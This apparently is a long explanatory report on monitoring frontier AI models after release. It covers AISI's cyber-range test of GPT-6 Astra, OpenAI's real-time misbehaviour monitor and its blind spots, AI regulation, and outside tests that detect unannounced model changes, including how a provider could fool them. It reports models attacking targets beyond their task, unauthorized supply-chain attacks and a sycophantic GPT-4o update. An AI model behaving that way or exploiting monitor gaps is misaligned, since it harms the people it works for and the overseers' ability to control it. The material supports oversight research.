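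In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes give 95% confidence that its true success rate is above about 78% on this network and under these conditions. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, since all twelve runs attacked the same one.

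The conditions partly favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ones:

- AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards.
- No human or AI defenders responded to the attack.
- One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A faulty router setting let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside, although they still had no login details.

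The router fault weakens the result as a measure of capability, but the missing safeguards don't. Because of the fault, the test showed what the models could do once inside a network, but not how often they would get in. Other conditions worked against the models. AISI thinks better software around them, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results, and calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026).

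The result closely fits the second route to Critical, because both models planned and carried out an original attack on a hardened target from a one-line goal. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* (2026), from the Romanian outlet CursDeGuvernare, reports that AISI considers the result to support OpenAI's rating for both models. But the result appeared 89 days after GPT-6 Astra's release, too late to inform the release decision.

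The test also shows how quickly an indicator can lose its usefulness. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Models solved it the first time AISI used it. The two Astra models can no longer be distinguished by success rate, but they still differ in cost and time. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168. A dashboard that plotted dollars per success would still have shown progress after the success rate reached 100%.

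Part of the response to this alert had to come from people with no control over the models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix known flaws within hours instead of days. It also cited AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months. Counting from Astra's release, anyone could be able to download models with similar abilities between January and March 2027. OpenAI's restrictions can protect defenders only until then, and much of their value is in giving defenders time to prepare.

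### A 30-minute alert for behaviour

A capability evaluation may take days or weeks, which is too slow to stop an agent that is breaking into a system now. OpenAI therefore built a much faster alert to detect bad behaviour while a model works.

In OpenAI's monitoring system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole session. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive acts and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting such activity. If a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish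 within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This puts the burden of proof on continuing. It also turns an alert into an action by default, which most capability thresholds do not.

OpenAI estimates the cost at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the activity it monitors. Stages keep this figure down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the small detectors add 5% to the cost of each session and pass on one session in 50, and that investigating a session costs 7.5 times as much as running it. The total is

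$$0.05 + 0.02 \times 7.5 = 0.20$$

or 20%. Investigating every session would cost 750%. The saving comes with a risk, because the investigators never see what the small detectors miss.

The two 30-minute periods allow up to an hour between detection and a pause. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a pause within an hour would have interrupted it if the attack had been detected early. An hour might be too long with a faster model or a weakly defended target. The public version of the system stops suspicious activity automatically, without waiting for a person. ChatGPT and Codex users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops. OpenAI admits that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

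Monitoring coverage matters as much as speed. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model had tools. Later tests suggested to OpenAI that the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, the company already had adequate safeguards but had not applied them where the breach happened. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

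The system records behaviour, not capability, and the two can differ widely. In its own tests, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard exploit tasks next to tempting targets in the surrounding system. Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none, although Astra is the far better hacker. A company that took few alerts from a behaviour monitor as a sign of low capability would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

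A clean result in one setting does not establish a general propensity either. On 28 September, AISI reported that in its simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had already added a note to its system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The monitor is a good way to stop some harmful actions quickly, but, as with other usage records, a lack of alerts proves very little.

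### What the law requires after release

OpenAI set all these deadlines for itself. There are also legal duties, some triggered by changes in a model's abilities and others mainly by something going wrong.

The EU's rules do the most to make developers track capability. Companies have had to comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice sets out one way to meet the duties for the most advanced models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows it complies with the Act (CSET, 2025). Companies that don't sign must still satisfy the Act by other means, and Meta has said it won't sign.

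Under the Code, a company must define measurable risk tiers by capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. During development and after release, it runs quick evaluations at trigger points, which it may define by time, computing power, new tools or wider access. It must allow a safety margin for weak elicitation and later improvements. If the risk is unacceptable, or is likely to become unacceptable soon, the company must fix the problem before it proceeds, and if necessary restrict or withdraw the model.

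After release, the company gathers information about the model's capabilities and propensities from sources such as user feedback, bug bounties and outside research. With some exceptions, it also gives independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model's capabilities change materially, the company updates its report to the EU's AI Office. If the change is deliberate, such as further training, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the new version. The company must also update its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, the model has not changed.

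Unlike most rules, the Code also gives a company grounds to update its report on a model whose weights have not changed, if improved test methods suggest that an earlier assessment was materially wrong. The deadline for that update is only a "reasonable amount of time". Incidents have fixed reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A regulator can therefore enforce prompt reporting more easily for incidents than for dangerous capabilities.

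The three American state laws focus on published plans and incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they set and assess capability thresholds. They must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

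New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must then publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

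| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Main duty concerning capability after release | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | Monitor it and update the risk report if it changes materially | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | In force | Follow the company's own framework; report on substantially modified models | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
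| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework; no general duty to keep retesting | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | No general duty to keep retesting; yearly audits from 2028 | Not the law's main addition |

The exploit-writing model from earlier scored 58% in tests before release, against a capability threshold of 75%. If someone published free software a year later that let the same model solve 78% of the tasks, a developer that follows the Code would have to reassess the risk and update its report. In the three states, the discovery alone would probably not trigger any legal duty unless the developer had promised in its framework to retest. A new ability that nobody has yet misused does not meet California's definition of a critical incident, which mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get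 around controls.

Even the Code would not have required OpenAI to announce its finding on 7 August. A company must give the AI Office its report on a model by the time it releases the model on the market, or sometimes up to 15 business days later if it first sends a shorter version. The regulator could therefore learn of a crossing only at release, which in Astra's case was 27 days after the developer learned of it. CSET adds that the Code requires little publication, so the public might learn even less.

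The EU and California both rely heavily on thresholds that companies set themselves. CSET argues that defining the tiers beforehand stops a provider from adjusting its risk tolerance just before a release. That seems too strong, since the Code lets companies update their frameworks as long as they log and explain each change for the AI Office. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but a developer that has weakened its framework has less demanding commitments to meet.

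### Would a company pause alone?

The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), produced by the non-profit Future of Life Institute with a panel of seven experts, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Several had also endorsed a joint slowdown in principle, but none offered to go first. They would slow down only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together under terms that everyone could verify.

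The companies argue, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy, that a developer that pauses alone may not make the world safer if less careful rivals carry on. For similar reasons, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

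The strength of this argument depends on the length of the pause. Suppose a careful developer is ready to release a dangerous model four months before a careless rival. A two-month pause delays the danger by two months and gives the careful developer time to finish its safeguards. A six-month pause delays it by only four, because the rival releases its own model in month four. The last two months bring no benefit, and the careful developer loses customers, influence and a chance to give defenders a strong model first. But the rival would have released its model in month four anyway, so a company that claims pausing makes matters worse, and not just that it stops helping, has to rely on those indirect losses, which are plausible but hard to measure.

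AI developers' leads over their rivals are short. Anthropic overtook GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's general index about two months after Astra's release, and open-weight developers may catch up in four to six months. OpenAI's two-week training pause is much shorter than either period. The concern that rivals will catch up is therefore a reasonable objection to an open-ended pause by one company, but a weak reason to refuse a short pause to install safeguards.

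The argument is even weaker for accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face breach. If each of three developers has a 2% chance a month of a serious breach by a model in training, the chance of at least one is about 5.9%. If one developer stops training, the chance falls to about 4%, even if the other two continue.

The Index's evidence ends on 3 June, two months before the Astra finding. OpenAI's framework still required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and in August the company slowed its work without waiting for its competitors. This suggests that conditional pledges have some value, but it doesn't refute the Index's complaint, because the pause was short and followed a public embarrassment. A pledge matters most when keeping it would mean losing the lead to a competitor, and no company has yet publicly faced that choice.

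Conditional promises can work, as arms treaties show, but they need a trigger and someone to verify that it has been met. If four companies each promise to stop once the other three have stopped, none will stop, even if all would prefer a joint pause. The Index points out that the companies' proposals do not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

One of its recommendations is that OpenAI commit to notifying the authorities whenever a model crosses a risk threshold. A confidential notice would give rivals no obvious advantage, so the argument about competition gives OpenAI little reason to refuse. OpenAI informed the White House about Astra voluntarily, and could decide not to do so next time.

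## Detecting unannounced changes in a deployed model

OpenAI could always tell which version of Astra it was running. Customers, outside testers and regulators rarely have that information, because a company can change a deployed system without changing its name. Researchers have therefore developed tests that detect such changes from outside. The best are now cheap and very sensitive, but they detect changes in a model's outputs, which are easy to mistake for changes in its ability.

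### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

The best-known case of this confusion is from 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They first asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that the share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse at mathematics.

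But all 500 numbers were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". A model that always answers "prime", without doing any arithmetic, scores 100% on a list of primes. If its default answer flips, its score drops to zero, even though its ability to identify primes hasn't changed. On a list with equal numbers of primes and composites, it would score 50% both times.

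Chen and colleagues later tested GPT-4 on a balanced list of 1,000 primes and composites, and its accuracy still fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version answered "composite" about 99% of the time, which fits the explanation that the model was guessing. But guessing doesn't explain the March score, which implies that the model recognised about 70% of the composites as well as nearly all of the primes. The results probably differ from Narayanan and Kapoor's because the two tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30. About 95% of the composites in the range have a factor below 30, which can make them easy to recognise, as with the even number 16,450.

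The March version of GPT-4 showed some skill that the June version did not, but this doesn't prove that the June version had lost it. When told to think step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version wrote about four, barely enough for a yes or no. The gap between the versions was 32.9 points with that instruction and 8.6 without it, so most of the drop came from a change in GPT-4's propensity to reason when told to. To find out whether the June version had lost the ability, someone would have had to search for a prompt that made it reason again.

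A similar problem affected the study's coding test, which counted an answer as correct only if it ran exactly as delivered. The June version added ordinary text around its code, which lowered its score even when the code was right.

Behavioural drift is a change in how a deployed system responds to the same inputs. A tester can detect it by repeating old prompts. Capability change is a change in the best the system can do, so the tester has to search for good prompts for each version separately and compare the results. The distinction may not matter much to a customer whose product has stopped working, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether a model has become more dangerous.

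Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a model's capabilities should stay largely the same after release, because it acquires them in expensive pre-training that companies never repeat, while later fine-tuning mostly affects behaviour. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because developers have since put far more effort into reinforcement learning after pre-training, which can add abilities. An update released under the same model name could therefore raise a model's capability substantially.

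### What can change behind a fixed name

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a model name only directs a request to a service. The provider assembles that service from many parts and updates them on separate schedules. Two customers may also get different versions at the same time because they live in different regions, pay for different accounts or belong to different experiment groups.

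In the table, "delivery" means how much of the model's existing ability reaches the user.

| What changes | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI's update of GPT-4o in April 2025 | Ability, behaviour or both |
| The whole model | Together AI redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a newer one twice its size in January 2026 | Usually both |
| Numerical precision | A host stores the weights at lower precision to save money | Behaviour, and often some loss of ability |
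| Sampling settings and reasoning effort | Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code in March 2026 | Delivery |
| Hidden instructions | Grok ran on X with altered instructions in three incidents in 2025 | Behaviour, sometimes delivery |
| Tools and document search | A provider adds web access | Ability of the deployed system, but not of the model |
| Filters | A provider blocks more requests about hacking | Delivery |
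| Routing | Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong servers in August 2025 | Delivery |
| Hardware and serving software | A faulty setting put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers from Claude | Delivery |

Only the first three can change the model's own abilities. Adding a tool can still make a deployed system more dangerous, and removing a filter can let users reach an ability the model already had.

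A model's version name is not a reliable guide to whether its configuration has changed. OpenAI's API can return a "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the configuration behind an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes over two months under six model names. The fingerprint varied under every name, including the dated names that customers choose to get a fixed version. This is not proof that OpenAI kept retraining its dated models, since an update to the server software could also produce a new code.

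Without a reliable identifier, a test result can become what Ristea and Mavroudis call "unbound": it may be true of the system that someone tested, but nobody can establish whether that system is still in use. After reports in late December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, for example, it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which version had replaced it. A law that requires companies to disclose substantial modifications is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can tell when one took place.

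### Comparing two sets of answers

Since labels are unreliable, outside testers have to examine the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical problem, in which two samples either come from the same source or do not. The test works as follows:

1. The tester chooses about 25 prompts, such as opening lines from Wikipedia articles that the model has to continue.
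2. The tester collects about ten answers to each prompt from a trusted reference and ten from the service under test, with identical settings.
3. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and counts how often they match.
4. It calculates a distance between the two samples (A and B):

$$\text{distance} = \text{similarity within A} + \text{similarity within B} - 2 \times \text{similarity between A and B}$$

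5. It shuffles the answers between the samples many times and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a distance as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

If two answers from the same source match at 30% of positions on average, and two answers from different sources match at 26%, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.08. If the sources were identical, the distance would be close to zero.

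The test requires independent answers and a trustworthy reference. For an open-weight model, a tester can produce the reference by running the published weights. For a closed model, the only reference is usually a sample saved earlier from the same service. Comparing new answers with that sample can reveal a change over time, but not whether the service was providing the advertised model when the sample was saved.

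With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against reduced precision and watermarks (hidden patterns that mark text as machine-made). It did much worse when the precision fell only from 32 bits to 16. A harder form of the test, which compares characters instead of tokens, detected nearly every swap between different models. The exceptions were closely related Llama models, which it distinguished about 75% of the time.

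In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints (the addresses at which companies serve a model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints served something different from Meta's published weights, and some differed more from the original than a completely different model would have.

A large distance between two versions does not necessarily mean a large loss of ability. On a set of coding problems, distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between versions. Some pairs were far apart even though both versions got more than 90% of the problems wrong, because one wrote faulty code and the other wrote nonsense.

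*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to provide well-known companies' models. The versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 sold by one such service gave measurably different answers from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. According to the study, passing the test does not certify a service, because the result covers only the prompts the tester tried.

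### Testing one behaviour, with a tolerance

A customer who needs safe or accurate answers may not care whether the wording has changed. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a behavioural shift audit, which looks for changes in one chosen quality, such as toxicity. The tester gives the old and new versions the same prompts and uses a program to score each answer for that quality between 0 and 1.

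The audit then uses the betting method described earlier, again with an alarm at $20. A small neural network uses the scores so far to bet on how the two versions' next scores will differ.

The audit's main innovation is a tolerance, ε, for differences too small to matter. After each prompt, the program divides the gambler's money by *e*<sup>ε</sup> so that small winnings don't build up and trigger an alarm. If the bets earn 2% per prompt, the money reaches $20 after about 150 prompts with no tolerance, and after about 190 with ε at 0.0038. With ε at 0.076, the gambler has a net loss of about 5.5% per prompt, so the alarm will almost certainly never sound.

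These two tolerances come from an experiment with Meta's Llama 3. The smaller one is how much the model's toxicity changed under different sampling settings. The larger one is how much it changed when the model was trained to refuse less. Choosing the tolerance this way is sensible, because it ties an abstract number to a change people understand.

Richter and colleagues trained the safety behaviour out of three models in small steps. With up to 2,000 prompts, the audit detected almost 80% of even the slightest changes, and false alarms stayed below 5%. When they used translation quality as the score, the audit needed only about 100 prompts to distinguish Llama 3, which averaged 0.17, from a model built for many languages, which averaged 0.30. The method can therefore measure performance on a skill if the scoring program measures that skill, although a fixed prompt may not bring out all of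 a model's ability.

The audit's main weakness is that it needs a reliable scoring program, which nobody has for deception, for instance. It is also poor at detecting a backdoor, which changes a model's behaviour only when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. And a customer has to save the old version's answers before the provider removes it, because it can't be queried afterwards.

### Tracking token probabilities

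Much of what a model computes does not appear in its output text. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some services report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that sending a one-letter prompt and tracking these numbers can reveal tiny changes to the model.

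One monitor sends the letter "x", asks for a single token and records the log-probabilities of the candidate tokens. These fluctuate slightly even when the model is unchanged, mainly because of other requests the server is processing at the same time. So the monitor averages several readings for each token and compares the averages from two periods. The test value is the mean size of the changes. If the averages for three tokens move by 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, it is 0.10. The monitor then shuffles the readings between the periods to estimate how often chance alone would produce a value that large.

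In tests on 290 altered versions of five small models, the log-probability method had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for model equality testing. AUC is the probability that a changed model will get a higher test value than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost 14 cents a year with log-probabilities, $146 with model equality testing and $332 with the algebra questions. The log-probability method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of training that changes the weights much less.

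Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. They suspected 37 changes, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. If OpenAI's fingerprints were already changing as often as they did in the later study, most of those changes had little effect on the outputs.

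There was no official record to check most of these findings against, so the monitor reported a change only when the test value was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Even a reported change might not matter. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial adjustment.

The method also works only if providers support it. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models, returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token monitoring impossible there.

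### Newer tests that need only text

A successor published in 2026 gets similar results without log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are practically tied. If a model's internal scores for the two tokens differ by Δ and the sampling temperature is *T*, it chooses the higher-scoring one with probability

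$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

When two tokens are exactly tied, each appears half the time. If an update raises one token's score by 0.01, its share at a temperature of 1 rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a huge sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, its share rises to 99.995%, and the other token almost never appears.

To find border inputs, the monitor sends many short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs. Every later check takes three new answers per prompt. A prompt with two answers that are still equally likely will give three identical answers 25% of the time, but all five prompts will do so in only about one check in 1,000.

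Hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices and detect changes with an AUC of 0.9. The best earlier text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. About 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints in the study had at least one border input. The exceptions included two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, which also hid the first token.

The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days in early 2026 and found lasting changes in eight. One matched Together AI's public notice that it had replaced the small Mistral model. A notice about a DeepSeek model may explain two more, although it came from a different provider. The remaining five had no public explanation.

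Substitution is harder to detect when a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Diverting 5% of requests changes any average by one-twentieth as much as a complete switch would. *API-TAIL* (October 2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. Partial substitution adds a few such answers and leaves most others unchanged, whereas an honest change of temperature or hidden instructions tends to shift all the answers a little. In tests on real services and artificial mixtures, the method detected low rates of substitution with few queries.

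*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of prompts for every model, so a monitor doesn't have to search for border inputs for each model and can compare many providers more easily.

| Test | What an outsider needs | Reported performance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text from a trusted reference | 77.4% median power | Under $1 per audit |
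| Behavioural shift audit | Answers from both versions and a scoring program | Almost 80% detection of the slightest changes | Hundreds to 2,000 prompts |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | AUC of 0.915 | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| Border inputs | Text from a very low temperature | AUC of 0.9 | $2.20 a year, hourly |

The figures for performance are not directly comparable, because the researchers tested different models and changes.

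### What only the provider can check

Customers can run all four tests, but none of the tests shows which part of the system changed. A provider can check its own records to find out. It can also load the old and new weights on the same machine to distinguish a change in the model from a fault in delivery.

A provider can also easily defeat an outside test. If a tester sends the letter "x" every hour, the provider can recognise the probe and send it to the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis consider a subtler case, in which a provider tunes a new version to answer the expected probes just as the old one did. The tester would then find no difference, however many of those probes it sent. Testers can make this harder by keeping their prompts secret and varying them. A provider caught cheating would also probably suffer more than one that had announced an update.

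Attestation is a stronger remedy, but it requires the provider's cooperation because the provider's infrastructure must produce cryptographic evidence of which system is running. Full mathematical proofs that an answer came from a particular model are still far too slow for everyday use. One method takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

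### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

A company with full access to its model can still miss a problem. Between 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

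OpenAI had tested the update on mathematics, coding, general usefulness, personality and safety, and the results generally looked good. A small group of users who tried it also seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. None of its release tests measured sycophancy.

The trial with users was especially unlikely to catch the problem. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The trial then measured success partly by the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please users would do well.

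A general change detector would not have helped either, since OpenAI knew it had changed the weights. A behavioural shift audit with a reasonable score for sycophancy probably would have helped, but someone would first have had to choose to test for it. The update also shows that a model's behaviour can change a great deal while its scores on ordinary ability tests stay flat.

### Three faults in serving Claude

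Later in 2025, three infrastructure faults made Claude's answers worse for some users, though Anthropic had not meant to change its models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the faults in unusual detail.

| Fault | Began | What happened | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 4 September |
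| Output corruption | 25 August | A wrong setting occasionally produced foreign characters or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Token selection | 25–26 August | New code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most likely token | 4 and 12 September |

The routing fault first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Because follow-up messages usually went to the same server, some people had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing.

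Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. Its status-page post *Model output quality* (2025) reported on 12 September that the company had found the causes, more than five weeks after the first fault began.

Anthropic says its evaluations were too noisy and did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The small share of affected requests also made the fault hard to detect. Suppose Claude normally succeeds at 70% of tasks but at only 35% when a request goes to the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall success rate falls by 0.28 percentage points. By the formula used earlier, a tester would need about 330,000 questions before the fault and as many after it to detect this reliably. At the peak of 16%, the drop is 5.6 percentage points, and about 830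 questions before and 830 after are enough. Even then, the tester has to send them through the same servers as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

Privacy rules also slowed the search because engineers could not freely read the conversations where something had gone wrong. The complaints were hard to interpret because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms.

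### The same complaint in 2026

Anthropic had a similar incident in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make Claude Code faster. It reversed this on 7 April after customers objected.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
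- On 16 April, it added a hidden instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks without finding a problem. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7.

None of these changes affected the API, and a test can only detect changes in the parts of the system that its requests pass through. Someone tracking Claude's log-probabilities or border inputs through the API would have correctly found nothing wrong with the model, while Claude Code's users were getting worse results. Many of Anthropic's own staff were in a similar position because they used a different build from the public one.

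### Retesting every day

The obvious way to detect unannounced changes is to run the same tasks on the deployed product every day and publish the results. DailyBench, a public tracker, ran benchmarks on five models four times a day. According to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. That is about $1,800 a year, which is a small sum for a company but a lot for a volunteer. Coding agents are more expensive to retest because each task can involve many steps.

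A daily test also has to be large. With 50 coding tasks and a success rate of about 50%, the standard error is 7 points, so a ten-point fall between days may well be luck. If Anthropic's 3% means three percentage points, a tracker using fresh tasks would need about 3,400 before the change and 3,400 after it to detect the drop reliably. At 50 a day, that takes more than two months, but the faulty instruction was in use for four days. Repeating the same tasks reduces the number needed to about 680 if only 10% of them switch between success and failure, which would still take two weeks.

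Daily retests are therefore better for catching large failures, or small ones that last for months. Combining them with a cheap change detector makes more sense. If a thorough capability evaluation costs $500, running it weekly costs $26,000 a year. Running it quarterly and whenever a detector finds a change costs about $2,500 a year if there is one change. The customer should still run a few end-to-end tasks in the product each day, because a detector on the API would miss a fault like those in Claude Code.

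### From a detected change to a capability test

A positive result shows that the outputs differ from the reference by more than chance would explain, at least on the prompts used. This is not enough to conclude that the weights have changed, that the model has improved or declined, or that anyone has acted dishonestly. The limitation matters more for highly sensitive tests, which also detect changes that make no practical difference.

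The next step is to measure the ability in question twice, once with the old prompts and once with the best prompts the tester can find for the new version. Suppose a model used to solve 60% of a set of exploit tasks with standard prompts and 70% with the best ones. After a detector finds a change, the new scores might be any of these:

| Standard prompts | Best prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
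| 45% | 70% | Behaviour has drifted, and customers need new prompts |
| 45% | 52% | The model has lost ability, or a fault is impairing it |
| 60% | 82% | The model has gained ability that standard prompts do not bring out |
| 60% | 70% | The change has not affected this skill |

The third row is the most worrying for safety because a dashboard that repeats the same prompts would show no change. If the capability threshold is 75%, the model has crossed it. For the second row, the provider can run the weights on a system known to work. If the score recovers, the fault was in delivery.

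Outsiders can rarely complete this step for dangerous skills, because the public version refuses the tasks. After a positive result, they can still ask the provider what it changed and whether it has repeated its capability tests. When the researchers who tracked log-probabilities asked four providers about suspected changes in mid-2025, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

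## Abilities that monitoring does not show

Even a provider with full access to a model may not know everything the model can do. OpenAI used four evaluations to test GPT-6 Astra for Critical-level biological abilities. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that the model did not need to be treated as Critical in biology. In the model's system card, OpenAI also calls its evaluations a "lower bound" on what the model might do with better prompting, further training or longer runs.

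Every developer has to reason this way at some point, because testing could go on for ever. But the step from "no indicator crossed its threshold" to "the model lacks the dangerous ability" depends on five premises:

1. The tests cover the skill that matters.
2. The testers' elicitation was good enough to bring it out.
3. The model tried.
4. The tested system was at least as capable as anything users can build.
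5. Nothing relevant has changed since the test.

Suppose each premise has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all five are true is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. Suppose also that experts put the chance of a dangerous ability at 20% before testing, and that the tests would detect it only if all five premises held. After a clean result, the chance is still

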